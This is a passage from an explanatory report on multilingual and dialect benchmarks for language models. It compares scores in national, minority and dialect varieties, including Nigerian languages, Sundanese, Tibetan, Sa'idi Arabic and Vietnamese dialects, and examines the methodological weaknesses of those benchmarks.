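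*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) found that models often did better in English than in a country's own main language. It asked them, in seven languages, about the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries. Its results may differ from BLEnD's because the subjects differ, but the origin of the questions may also matter, since models did better in the language of the source material on both benchmarks. Tanwar and colleagues took their facts from English Wikipedia and used software to translate the questions, whereas BLEnD's answers came from local residents, mostly in their own languages.

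A model's general weakness in a language could also hide an advantage in local knowledge. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that weakness from the comparison. They gave 79 models multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. Some questions required local knowledge and came from regional benchmarks, many based on exams. Others were general questions, such as science questions, that did not require local knowledge.

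They measured a model's ability on a scale based on odds. On this scale, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

They then calculated three gaps for each model and language:

- GlobalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions
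- LocalGap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on local questions
- KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

The GlobalGap averaged −0.79 and was never positive. A gap of that size would lower a score of 70% in English to about 51% in the local language. The LocalGap averaged +0.48 for Chinese and +0.42 for French but was near or below zero for most other languages. The GlobalGap for Chinese was −0.44, so the KnowledgeGap is 0.48 + 0.44 = 0.92.

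The KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the local language usually gives better access to local knowledge, but that models' weaker skill in the language masks this advantage. If so, a low score in a language such as Telugu need not mean that a model lacks knowledge of Telugu culture, and better training in Telugu could improve access to knowledge already in the model.

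The 98% may also arise because models do better on a question's original wording, or because they saw the original tests in training. The general questions were originally in English, and the researchers used translations into the local languages. The local questions were originally in the local languages, and a model translated them into English. Either explanation would therefore lower the GlobalGap and raise the LocalGap, and subtracting one from the other would add the two distortions together. Native speakers checked the English translations and the team dropped the poor ones, but this does not deal with questions that models had memorised. Writing new questions in each language, as Global PIQA did for one of its two sets, would reduce the problem.

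The scale can also create a positive KnowledgeGap by itself. Suppose that a model knows the answers to 80% of the general questions and 40% of the local ones in English, and picks one of four options at random for the rest. Suppose also that switching to the local language costs it a fifth of its known answers on both sets, so the language gives no special access to local knowledge:

- general questions: the score falls from 85% to 73%, a GlobalGap of −0.74
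- local questions: the score falls from 55% to 49%, a LocalGap of −0.24
- KnowledgeGap: −0.24 + 0.74 = +0.50

Zhang and colleagues report average KnowledgeGaps of 0.68 to 0.95 for groups of languages. Lucky guesses could account for a good part of these gaps if the local questions were harder for the models.

Positive LocalGaps are better evidence because they compare scores on the same questions in two languages, with no subtraction between question sets. The average LocalGap is positive for Chinese and French, and the four commercial models in the study (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) did better on most sets of local questions in the local language than in English. The original wording may still have helped them, however.

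*NaijaFacts* found no similar effect. Asking in Yorùbá reduced the models' correct answers about Nigeria and about the United Kingdom by the same share. This may be because Nigeria publishes its official statistics in English. Asking in a local language can only help a model draw on what people have written in that language, which probably includes more about festivals and food than about fertility rates.

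### Which country does the answer assume?

The language of a question can also change what a model takes the question to be about. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, with no sign of the user's country. They put each request to five small or medium-sized models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, ten times per language.

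They then translated all the replies into English and asked another model, Cohere's Command A, which of six cultures each reflected. It assigned most replies to the culture associated with the original language. A request in Hindi, for example, tended to produce advice that assumed an Indian setting. The replies in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew also scored consistently lower for quality than those in English.

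The categories were English or Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American and Jewish, with none for a reply that assumed no particular culture. Some replies may therefore have received a label based on a single currency or place name. With only 20 requests and one automatic judge, the experiment is better evidence that the shift exists than of how often it occurs. *Language over Content* (2025) offers some support, reporting that the internal paths Gemma 2 used to answer cultural questions changed more when the language changed than when the country did.

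Jain and Chopra also translated more than 750 of CulturalBench's questions into the other five languages. The accuracy of one model, Qwen3-14B, varied significantly with the language, whereas adding different strings of random text made no significant difference. This confirms that the choice of language affects scores on cultural knowledge, but it does not show that each country's own language works best.

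A hint about which culture a question concerns can raise a benchmark score without any gain in knowledge. GPT-4, for example, did better on *IndoCulture* when the prompt named the province. When a question doesn't name a country, asking it in Turkish rather than English gives a similar hint. Researchers can remove most of this advantage by naming the country in both language versions, as Afolabi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did, and as Tonja and colleagues did in their main tests.

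Users rarely name their country when they ask for advice, so they are more affected when a model assumes it from their language. The assumption will often be right for a Hindi speaker in Delhi, but a Hindi speaker in London who asks how to register a business may get advice that applies in India.

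## Does a score in the main language carry over to minority languages?

*NaijaFacts* covers four Nigerian languages, Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá and Nigerian Pidgin, which are among the largest of the country's 500 or so. A model that handles all four may still fail in a smaller one. To find out, researchers need a test that covers several languages of the same country, and few benchmarks do.

The broadest is *Global PIQA* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2025), which covers 141 language varieties. More than 350 people in over 65 countries contributed, most of them researchers who took part in return for co-authorship. A version revised in 2026 reports results for 146 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark has two sets of questions:

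- The cultural split has 100 questions for each of 136 varieties. Contributors wrote them for their own language, often about local food, customs or folklore, and aimed for questions that an average native speaker could answer. Each has two options, so guessing scores 50%.
- The parallel split has 103 questions in 131 varieties, about matters such as the properties of objects, the order of events and simple counting. Two English speakers wrote them with as little cultural content as possible, Gemini translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. Each has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

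The parallel split is better for comparing languages because the questions are the same. To compare the two splits with each other, it helps to remove the effect of guessing. If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, then:

share of answers known = (score − guessing score) ÷ (1 − guessing score)

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 60% means that it knows 47% of the answers when there are four options, but only 20% when there are two.

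### Eight languages of Nigeria

The table gives the best score any model achieved in each of the benchmark's eight Nigerian languages, and the estimated share of answers known.

| Language | Parallel split | Answers known | Cultural split | Answers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 96% | 95% | 96% | 92% |
| Igbo | 95% | 93% | 93% | 86% |
| Yorùbá | 93% | 91% | 90% | 80% |
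| Urhobo | 66% | 55% | 89% | 78% |
| Isoko | 60% | 47% | 96% | 92% |
| Idoma | 37% | 16% | 75% | 50% |
| Ekpeye | 33% | 11% | 65% | 30% |

High scores in the larger languages clearly do not carry over to the smaller ones. On the same translated questions, the best result falls from at least 93% in the first four languages to between 33% and 66% in the others. (For Ekpeye, another table by Chang and colleagues gives 32% and 70%.)

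Even the 33% for Ekpeye probably overstates the best model's ability in the language, because it is the highest of seven models' scores. The seven commercial models scored between 18% and 33% in Ekpeye, which was the worst language for six of them. Their average was 26%, almost exactly the score expected from guessing. If all seven had guessed at random, the best would have reached 33% about three times in ten.

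Gemini's translations are further evidence that models barely know these languages. Native speakers had to rewrite much of the text, changing an average of 274 characters per question in Ekpeye, 209 in Idoma and 132 in Urhobo, compared with 25 across all varieties.

Some of the gap may still come from the questions. Ekpeye has no words for north, south, east and west, so the team dropped two questions from that version. The Urhobo translator reported that the language has only three colour words and borrowed words for blue and yellow. The team dropped another question from every version because at least 25 varieties use the same verb for "melt" and "dissolve". Other awkward questions may remain, and Chang and colleagues give no human scores for any of the four smaller Nigerian languages. Human scores exist for 12 varieties, only on the cultural split, and average 95%.

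Scores in Isoko are 60% on the parallel split and 96% on the cultural split. This gap is puzzling because a model that reads Isoko poorly should have trouble with both. Only 40% of the Isoko questions in the cultural split are labelled "culturally specific", and the wrong options may be easy to rule out from a few familiar words. Chang and colleagues point out that models can answer many questions that mention a local dish or custom without knowing anything about it. The 96% is therefore weak evidence that models know how Isoko people live.

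### Minority languages with no gap

Nigeria's smaller languages are exceptions in this benchmark. On the parallel split, the best model scored at least 90% in 125 of the 131 varieties. In Spain, the best scores were 98% in Spanish and 99% in Catalan, Galician and Basque. The best scores were also close in Uyghur (99%) and Mandarin (100%), Sindhi (98%) and Urdu (99%), and Bhojpuri (99%) and Hindi (98%). Faroese, which has fewer than 100,000 speakers, reached 100%. For these questions and the strongest models, the score in Spanish would have been a good guide to the score in Basque.

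But when scores are this close to 100%, the test cannot detect differences that harder questions might reveal. The figures also use the best model for each language, whereas most users have only one model. Gemma 4 31B, the best model with downloadable weights in the comparison, averaged 91% in languages with plenty of digital text and 75% in those with little. A developer who chose it for its results in a national language could therefore end up with a product that works much worse in a minority language.

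### Indonesia, India and Pakistan

Several low-scoring languages appear only in the cultural split, where every language has its own questions. The table shows the best score in each language and the share of questions labelled culturally specific.

| Country | Language | Best score | Labelled cultural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Indonesian | 97% | 100% |
| Indonesia | Batak Karo | 98% | 34% |
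| Indonesia | Javanese | 93% | 62% |
| Indonesia | Sundanese | 70% | 6% |
| India | Hindi | 97% | 100% |
| India | Assamese | 98% | 100% |
| India | Meitei in Bengali script | 91% | 17% |
| India | Meitei in Meitei script | 64% | 100% |
| Pakistan | Urdu | 100% | 83% |
| Pakistan | Sindhi | 100% | 80% |
| Pakistan | Southern Balochi | 94% | 67% |
| Pakistan | Burushaski | 59% | 77% |

The 27-point gap between Indonesian and Sundanese is weak evidence about how well models know Sundanese culture, since only six of the 100 Sundanese questions are labelled cultural. It may also be weak evidence about how well they handle the language. The same group of contributors wrote the questions in Batak Karo, which has far fewer speakers, and models scored 98% on those. The Sundanese questions may be harder, or the answer key may contain errors. Chang and colleagues found and corrected two datasets, in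 languages they do not name, in which many answers were reversed.

The two rows for Meitei, the main language of the Indian state of Manipur, differ in script and content. One group adapted the Bengali-script questions from English and Hindi reasoning textbooks, then translated them. Another group wrote the Meitei-script questions about topics such as food, rituals and tools. The 27-point gap could come from the script, the subject matter or both. Transliterating each set of questions into the other script would make it possible to separate these causes.

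In Burushaski, a language of the mountains of northern Pakistan, the best model scored 59%, with a margin of error of about ten points either way, so it may have been guessing. Models do well in Urdu, Sindhi and Balochi, which are also spoken in Pakistan. Burushaski has no known relatives, so a model cannot draw on a similar language. Basque has none either, yet models scored 96% on its cultural split, which suggests that they can learn such a language if there is enough text.

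The cultural label itself is unreliable. It applies to 17% of the questions in Dhundari, a language of Rajasthan, 44% in Haryanvi and 82% in Braj, even though all three sets are translations from the same pool of questions. One of the lead authors, a native English speaker, assigned most of the labels using machine translations into English, and labelled a question cultural if it contained any word that did not translate well. A poor translation from Braj could therefore make an ordinary question look cultural.

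### Short answers from plain models

BLEnD's short-answer questions are harder than multiple choice. In 2024, Myung and colleagues found that 16 models averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English, 21% on those about Northern Nigeria in Hausa and 12% on those about Ethiopia in Amharic. Models did better in the local language than in English, except when the local language had little digital text.

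GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 show a similar pattern in the 2026 competition, where Ousidhoum and colleagues ran them as baselines with simple instructions and no examples or web search. The questions and the place are the same within each row below, so the difference between languages is due to the language.

| Place and language | GPT-4.1, local language | GPT-4.1, English | Qwen3, local language | Qwen3, English |
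|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, French | 78.6% | 67.4% | 71.6% | 59.8% |
| China, Chinese | 74.2% | 68.8% | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| Assam, Assamese | 47.6% | 54.2% | 39.4% | 49.6% |
| Basque Country, Basque | 46.0% | 53.6% | 31.4% | 47.6% |
| Ireland, Irish | 41.0% | 60.0% | 24.2% | 51.6% |

Both models scored higher when using French or Chinese and lower when using Assamese, Basque or Irish. In Hausa, GPT-4.1 scored 32.4% and Qwen3 only 10.2%. The competition's exact-match scoring may explain part of the drop in Irish, because the first letters of Irish words change in some grammatical contexts.

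These are also older models (GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025), and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. GPT-4.1 already did better in the local language than in English for at least one language that Myung and colleagues counted as having little text. It scored 68.4% on Azerbaijan in Azerbaijani and 61.8% in English.

Scores on the multiple-choice track should be interpreted differently because all its questions are in English. GPT-4.1's 93% for the Basque Country and 91% for Ireland show that it can recognise local customs described in English, but they don't measure its ability in Basque or Irish.

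### What competition systems add

The teams built larger systems around models like these, and some recovered much of the accuracy that the plain models lost. K-NLPers had three models answer separately and revise one another's answers before a final stage chose between them. It scored 54.8% in Irish, almost 14 points more than GPT-4.1. LocuPrompt answered in English and translated the result, which gave it 54.6% in Basque, about nine points more than GPT-4.1. Both results suggest that the underlying models were often capable of answering correctly even when they got a plain question in the minority language wrong.

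Other results look inflated. The team king001 scored 94.2% in Hausa, 96.2% in Sundanese and 99.2% in Assamese on the places from the original BLEnD, whose answers have been public since 2024. On the newly added places it averaged 59.5%, the same as plain GPT-4.1. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that companies had fine-tuned some of the models on the published answers. King001's scores in Sundanese and Assamese were also identical to its English scores for the same places, as one would expect if the answers were memorised. The 94.2% is therefore no evidence that the system understands Hausa, and K-NLPers' 40.8% is more realistic.

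In the original BLEnD, Indonesia is the only country with both a national row and a regional row in another language. Two teams, K-NLPers and GUIR, answered the same questions about Indonesia and about West Java, where most people speak Sundanese.

| System | Indonesia in Indonesian | Indonesia in English | West Java in Sundanese | West Java in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-NLPers | 73.2% | 58.4% | 50.8% | 42.8% |
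| GUIR | 73.2% | 57.8% | 49.2% | 45.4% |

The systems scored 22 to 24 points lower on West Java in Sundanese than on Indonesia in Indonesian. When both were tested in English, the gap was 12 to 16 points, so more than half of it remained. The remaining gap reflects weaker knowledge of West Java, differences between the two answer keys, or both. Compared with English, Sundanese raised scores by four to eight points, while Indonesian raised them by about fifteen. A score for Indonesia in Indonesian would therefore have been a poor guide to what a Sundanese speaker in Bandung could expect.

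### Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur in China

In *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) introduce CMILBench, a set of 24,663 test items in three of China's minority languages, Tibetan, Mongolian and Uyghur. They translated 57% of the items from Chinese benchmarks and took 11% from existing tests in the minority languages. The other 32% come from official language examinations and from material on history, folklore, traditional medicine and similar subjects. They used Gemini to turn this material into questions and answers, which experts then corrected.

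The table shows average scores out of 100 on general tasks, such as reading comprehension and mathematics, and on tasks about minority languages and cultures.

| Model | Tibetan, general | Tibetan, minority | Mongolian, general | Mongolian, minority | Uyghur, general | Uyghur, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71 | 67 | 65 | 48 | 68 | 66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66 | 53 | 43 | 32 | 65 | 58 |
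| GPT-5.1 | 60 | 36 | 30 | 16 | 67 | 58 |
| Qwen3-Max | 52 | 38 | 39 | 28 | 55 | 48 |
| Average of 14 models | 44 | 32 | 32 | 20 | 47 | 39 |

On the minority tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 58 in Uyghur and 16 in Mongolian, so a good score in one minority language is a poor guide to the score in another in the same country. Script may be part of the reason. The Mongolian items use the traditional vertical script of Inner Mongolia, but most people in the country of Mongolia write in Cyrillic, so text from there may help models less than one would expect.

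Li and colleagues also found that models scored 11 to 14 points lower on knowledge questions about the minorities than on knowledge questions translated from Chinese. They conclude that translated benchmarks underestimate how hard it is to serve these communities. This is plausible, but part of the gap may come from the question format, since many of the questions about minority culture require an open answer and many of the translated ones are multiple choice.

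The two highest-scoring models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, also graded the open answers. Their grades correlated fairly well with those of human experts (0.77 on a sample of 450 answers). They ranked the models in the same order, which makes it less likely that either strongly favoured its own answers.

The main results compare the three languages with one another, not with Standard Chinese, so they do not measure the gap within China. The translated items would allow that comparison because each has a Chinese original. Published books and examinations also reflect what institutions chose to print, which may differ from how Tibetan or Uyghur families live today.

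The best model's score of 99% in Uyghur on Global PIQA does not contradict these much lower scores. A model must read Uyghur to answer a simple question about everyday objects, but to answer one about Uyghur folklore or medicine, it also needs knowledge that may be rare in its training text.

### Why large languages can be poorly served

A model learns from text, and the amount of text in a language depends only loosely on how many people speak it. Global PIQA uses a common scale of digital resources, from 0 to 5, that puts Basque at level 4 and Javanese at level 1, although Javanese has roughly a hundred times as many speakers. Sundanese, with more than 30 million speakers, is also at level 1.

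Schools, government and publishing explain much of the difference. Basque has official status in most of the Basque Country, with schools, a broadcaster and public funding for language technology. Speakers of Javanese and Sundanese mostly learn to write formal texts in Indonesian, so they may hold a conversation in Sundanese and write the report about it in Indonesian. Existing text is also harder to combine when a language has competing spellings or scripts, as Meitei does.

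Missing data can also keep a language out of the tests. The Zhuang are China's largest minority, with nearly 20 million people, and their language appears on Chinese banknotes. Li and colleagues left it out of CMILBench because two of the newest large text collections contained no Zhuang and good data was hard to find. An average over the remaining languages therefore probably overstates how well models handle China's minority languages.

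Global PIQA has a similar gap despite its size. All its varieties from North and South America are forms of European languages, so Peru is covered in Spanish but not in Quechua, which has millions of speakers. Chang and colleagues hope to add Indigenous languages of the Americas, but they warn that adding languages is not always better and say that communities should decide whether and how to take part.

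The resource scale is only a rough guide to scores. Nigerian Pidgin is at level 0 but reached 96% on the parallel split, probably because much of its vocabulary comes from English. Igbo and Ekpeye are related languages, both at level 1, but the best scores were 95% in Igbo and 33% in Ekpeye. To know how a model performs in a particular language, a team has to test it in that language.

### Speaking the language and living the culture

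The people who speak a minority language and the people who share the minority's culture often overlap only partly. Many speakers are bilingual and use the national language at work, in writing and perhaps with a chatbot. Other members of the minority speak only the national language, often because of language shift, in which a community gives up one language for another over several generations. They may keep their grandparents' festivals, food and family customs but be unable to read a question in their grandparents' language.

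In Ireland's 2022 census, nearly 1.9 million people said they could speak Irish, but only about 72,000 spoke it daily outside school. Practically all Irish speakers also speak English. GPT-4.1 scored 41% in Irish and 60% in English, so they can avoid the 19-point loss by switching to English, but they then have to give up using Irish with the model. People who speak only a minority language, as some older villagers in Tibet or northern Pakistan do, can't switch to the main language.

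A test in a minority language also need not be about a distinct culture. The Braj and Haryanvi questions came from a pool that its writers had adapted to India in general. In BLEnD, the answers from annotators for Indonesia and West Java were among the most similar of any two places, as were those for the United States and the United Kingdom. Sundanese speakers' daily lives may thus have much in common with those of other Indonesians, despite the different language.

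A benchmark can also test knowledge of minority cultures in the national language. One of the groups that wrote Vietnamese questions for Global PIQA included the customs of some of Vietnam's more than 50 ethnic minorities. Many members of those minorities would use Vietnamese with a chatbot, but these questions don't measure how well a model handles Hmong or Khmer.

Most people who write such questions are bilingual. Contributors to Global PIQA generally had to work with English guidelines, and many are university researchers. They can judge whether a sentence in Idoma or Burushaski sounds natural, but their everyday lives may differ from those of people who speak only that language.

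Varying both the language and the topic of questions can show whether a model struggles with a minority language or with its speakers' culture. *BertaQA* (Etxaniz et al., 2024) does this with trivia questions in both Basque and English, some about Basque culture and others about the wider world. The leading models of the time did well on general topics but struggled with Basque ones, even in English. Newer models do much better on easier material, as the 96% score on Basque's cultural split shows.

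Further training on Basque text improved a model's answers about Basque culture, including those it gave in English. Text in a minority language can therefore help people who share the culture but no longer speak the language. This matters in the Basque region, where only a little over a third of adults speak Basque well.

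## What happens when the language is a dialect continuum?

Basque and Spanish are unrelated, so it is easy to tell which of them a question is in. Many other languages have no clear boundaries because they belong to a dialect continuum, in which small differences between neighboring villages add up over distance. A benchmark that treats such a language as a single entry tests only one variety, usually the standard one.

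### From village to village

The traditional dialects along the Rhine are a well-known example of a dialect continuum. The table shows five words in simplified spelling, going upstream from Wesel, near the Dutch border, to Karlsruhe.

| Around | I | make | village | that | apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wesel | ik | maken | dorp | dat | appel |
| Düsseldorf | ich | maken | dorp | dat | appel |
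| Cologne | ich | machen | dorp | dat | appel |
| Koblenz | ich | machen | dorf | dat | appel |
| Mainz | ich | machen | dorf | das | appel |
| Karlsruhe | ich | machen | dorf | das | apfel |

Each place differs from the next in one word, while Wesel and Karlsruhe differ in all five. The words change at different points along the river, so there is no obvious border. A linguist who divided the region by the word for "make" would group Düsseldorf with Wesel, and one who used the word for "village" would also include Cologne in that group.

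Linguists measure such differences with the edit distance, the smallest number of sounds you must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into another. *Machen* and *maken* have five sounds each, and replacing the *ch* sound with *k* turns the first into the second, so the distance is 1. Dividing by the number of sounds, here 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2, makes long and short words comparable. Counting letters would give a distance of 2, because *ch* is two letters, so linguists prefer to compare transcriptions of sounds.

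Other pairs need more edits. "Milk" is *mɔlkə* in the Frisian town of Grouw and *mɛlək* in Haarlem. Turning the first into the second takes three edits: replacing the first vowel, inserting a vowel after the *l* and deleting the final vowel. Averaging the number of edits over many words gives a distance between two places.

Heeringa and Nerbonne (2001), in *Dialect areas and dialect continua*, measured pronunciation differences among 27 Dutch towns and villages. Geography accounted for 65–81% of the variation, which supports the idea of a continuum. But across well-established dialect borders, pronunciation differed much more or less than geography predicted. They also discuss the older puzzle of a traveller who walks from village to village and rarely notices a large change. The traveller may be misled by comparing each village only with the last.

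In real dialect continua, speech changes gradually between some neighboring towns and abruptly between others. Testing a model on one town's dialect gives a fair idea of how well it handles the next town's, unless there is an abrupt change between them, but a poor idea of how well it handles the dialect of a town much farther along the continuum.

### Who decides where a language ends?

Language names mostly follow states and their schools. Villagers on either side of the Dutch–German border used to speak almost the same dialect, but one group learned to write Dutch and the other German. Bosnian, Croatian, Montenegrin and Serbian have separate standards based on the same dialect, Shtokavian, yet a Shtokavian speaker may struggle to understand some other dialects spoken in Croatia. Yugoslav planners based standard Macedonian on the local varieties least like standard Bulgarian, and many Bulgarians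 still regard Macedonian as a dialect of Bulgarian.

Kurdish shows what happens when several states divide a continuum. Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026), in *Versteasch du mi?*, describe a chain of varieties with more than 40 million speakers, mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Northern Kurdish uses a Latin alphabet and Central Kurdish an Arabic-based one, and Turkey banned the public use of Kurdish until 1991. The northern and central varieties now have some official support and appear in several large multilingual tests. Southern Kurdish, Laki, Zazaki and Hawrami appear in none of the five that Platzgummer and colleagues checked. (Linguists disagree about whether the last two are Kurdish.)

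A political border can become a linguistic one over time. Since the 19th century, dialects on each side of the Dutch–German border have moved towards their country's standard language, and the continuum between them has mostly disappeared. Standard languages also matter to users because most people write in one, even if they speak a dialect at home.

Databases and benchmarks usually identify languages by three-letter codes from ISO 639-3, an international standard. Bavarian is *bar*, Egyptian Arabic is *arz*, and Sa'idi Arabic, spoken in Upper Egypt, is *aec*. Some codes stand for a macrolanguage, a group of varieties that the standard lists as separate languages but people treat as one for some purposes. The code for Arabic, *ara*, covers more than two dozen varieties with their own codes, so a dataset labelled *ara* might contain formal written Arabic, Moroccan Arabic or a mixture.

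Varieties without their own language code are hard to track. About 300,000 people in northern Italy speak South Tyrolean dialects of German every day, but catalogues of language data count these dialects as Bavarian, which has about 15 million speakers. A good result for Bavarian may be weak evidence of how well a model handles South Tyrolean dialects. Having a code doesn't guarantee support either. Upper Saxon has a code and about two million speakers, but Platzgummer and colleagues found no Upper Saxon text in OPUS, a large collection of translated texts. Even more precise labels, such as the region codes in Global PIQA, divide a continuum into separate categories.

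### Half a billion speakers of Hindi

India's 2011 census shows how much a language's speaker count can depend on which mother tongues are grouped under it. Language Magazine reported that the census counted more than 528 million Hindi speakers, or 43% of the population. That total covers 56 mother tongues, and according to The Hindu, only about 26% of Indians named Hindi itself as theirs. Close to 40% of the people in the Hindi total, or about 200 million, named another mother tongue that the official *Abstract of Speakers' Strength of Languages and Mother Tongues* lists under Hindi.

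| Mother tongue counted under Hindi | Speakers in 2011 |
|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 50.6 million |
| Rajasthani | 25.8 million |
| Chhattisgarhi | 16.2 million |
| Bundeli | 5.6 million |
| Garhwali | 2.5 million |
| Braj | 1.6 million |
| Dhundhari | 1.5 million |

Even these names do not divide people neatly. Dhundhari is a variety spoken in Rajasthan, but the Census of India counts its speakers separately, so the Rajasthani figure covers only people who used that name. The census code list also has an entry for "Bagri Rajasthani". People gave 19,569 names for their mother tongues. After merging variants and leaving out names with fewer than 10,000 speakers, officials published 270 mother tongues, grouped into 121 languages.

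The grouping can change without any change in how people speak. Officials counted Maithili, a language of Bihar and Nepal, under Hindi from 1971 to 1991, according to a note to the table *Comparative Speakers' Strength of Scheduled Languages*. Maithili joined the list of languages in India's constitution in 2004 and now has its own total. Campaigners have asked for the same status for Bhojpuri and Rajasthani. ISO 639-3 already treats Bhojpuri as a separate language, with the code *bho*.

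A benchmark that pairs India with Hindi, as XL-SafetyBench does, might therefore seem to represent 43% of Indians, when only 26% call Hindi their mother tongue. The best scores on Global PIQA's translated questions were about as high in Bhojpuri as in Hindi, so this gap doesn't mean that models fail the rest of that 43%.

### One sentence, several dialects

Dialect labels imply that each text belongs to a single variety. The Arabic question *shu ismak?* ("what's your name?") is ordinary in Damascus, Beirut, Amman and Jerusalem. If a dataset labels it Syrian and a program identifies it as Lebanese, the program loses a point even though both labels are correct.

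This problem complicates one of the tests in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026), in which models had to continue a conversation in a particular country's dialect. An automatic judge gave GPT-5's replies 0.96 out of 1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.92. However, a language identification program assigned the expected language code to only 45% of GPT-5's replies and 51% of Gemini's.

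Some of those replies were probably in the wrong dialect, while others may have been natural in several. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it may have rated its own replies too highly. The identification program can be wrong too, since it recognised Modern Standard Arabic in only 72–76% of the replies these two models were supposed to write in it. Speakers from several countries could settle the question by marking every dialect in which a reply sounds natural.

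### Three abilities

Studies of dialects often measure different things under similar names. A model may need one or more of these abilities:

- Understanding dialect input means following a question in dialect, whatever its subject. An Egyptian student might ask about physics in Sa'idi.
- Knowing dialect words means being able to explain or use them. In Mainz, for example, *Bitzelwasser* is sparkling water.
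- Knowing local customs means knowing what people do, such as how they behave at an Emirati wedding, in whatever variety the question comes.

A model can often infer what a dialect sentence means from its context, even if it hasn't learned every word. It can also have learned a region's customs from books in the standard language and still misinterpret a message from someone who lives there.

### Sa'idi and Cairene questions

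In language technology, "Egyptian Arabic" usually means the speech of educated people in Cairo. Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026), in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, compared this variety with Sa'idi, Egypt's second most spoken dialect, which other Egyptians often stereotype as rural and uneducated.

They took sentences from a collection of Sa'idi speech and changed features to their Cairene equivalents, usually one at a time. This produced 134 minimal pairs, in which the two sentences differ only in the features under study. They also made a nonsense version of each sentence. Where Cairene marks the future with *h*, for example, the nonsense version used *d*, which does not mark the future in any Arabic dialect.

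The models did not answer questions in this experiment. Eida and colleagues calculated how probable each model found each sentence:

average log probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of pieces the model splits the sentence into, and each p is the probability the model gives to the next piece. Dividing by n keeps long sentences from scoring low just because they are long.

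Four of the five models ranked the Cairene version first about 80% of the time, the Sa'idi version about 18% and the nonsense version about 2%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 50%, about 39% and 11%. When Cairene ranked first, Sa'idi ranked second about 90% of the time, so the models treated Sa'idi as Arabic but gave it a lower probability than Cairene.

This preference is striking because the rest of each sentence was Sa'idi. It is not in itself an error, since a model that predicts text should give common forms a higher probability than rare ones. The preference did not appear in a separate comparison of sentences translated for three Egyptian cities, where the models ranked the version from Aswan, in Upper Egypt, first more often than the one from Cairo.

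Whether the preference harms users depends on the answers they get, so Eida and colleagues changed grammatical features in three sets of multiple-choice exam questions and gave the questions to three of the models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one set, written in Egyptian Arabic, with at least two features changed per question.

| Model | Cairene features | Sa'idi features | Nonsense features |
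|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 8B | 57.2 | 53.3 | 48.6 |
| NileChat 4B | 43.6 | 40.0 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2 | 36.4 | 36.5 |

Across all three sets, scores fell by 0.8 to 3.9 points when several features were changed to Sa'idi ones. Changing only one feature had effects ranging from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 1.7. Guessing would score about 29% on the set in the table, so Llama's score had little room to fall. Jais was the most consistent in scoring lower on Sa'idi, while many of the other models' differences were small enough to be due to chance.

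Eida and colleagues also report much larger drops, but these can overstate the effect of dialect. On one set, after a single feature changed from Cairene to Sa'idi, NileChat gave wrong answers to 35% of the questions it had answered correctly in Cairene. But it also gave wrong answers in Cairene to 32% of the questions it had answered correctly in Sa'idi. Most of the 35% therefore reflects unstable answers, since a model that often guesses will get a different set of questions right after almost any change in wording. The effect of the change to Sa'idi is the net loss, which was 1.7 points in this case.

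The true drop in scores could be larger, because the exam questions contained only a few Sa'idi features and none of the dialect's distinctive vocabulary. It could also be much smaller for the chatbots that most people use, because the study included no frontier model and the largest model tested on the exams had eight billion parameters.

### Along the coast of Vietnam

A study of Vietnamese shows more clearly how performance changes along a chain of dialects. In *How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?*, Tran, Chau and colleagues (2026) had local people rewrite 400 test items from standard Vietnamese for six dialect groups. The tasks were recognising emotions, judging whether one statement follows from another, and answering two kinds of questions about a text, which stayed in standard Vietnamese.

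Scores for ten models fell by 2.8 points on average, but the loss varied greatly from place to place. The last column of the table compares the perplexity of the dialect and standard versions, which measures how hard each text is for a small reference model to predict. A figure of 2 means that the dialect version was about twice as hard to predict as the standard one.

| Dialect group, north to south | Average change, ten models | Change, GPT-4o | Perplexity relative to standard |
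|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| Thanh Hoa | −2.2 | −0.4 | 1.9 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | −4.7 | −1.3 | 2.7 |
| Quang Binh to Hue | −6.2 | −1.9 | 3.3 |
| Da Nang to Binh Thuan | −2.4 | −0.3 | 1.9 |
| Southern | −1.8 | −2.0 | 1.5 |

The northern versions caused no loss, probably because standard Vietnamese is close to northern speech. The loss grows down the coast as far as Hue, then shrinks towards Ho Chi Minh City, whose dialect is farther from Hanoi but has far more speakers and probably more text online. A team that tested only the dialects of the country's two largest cities would have missed the worst results, which came from places between them.

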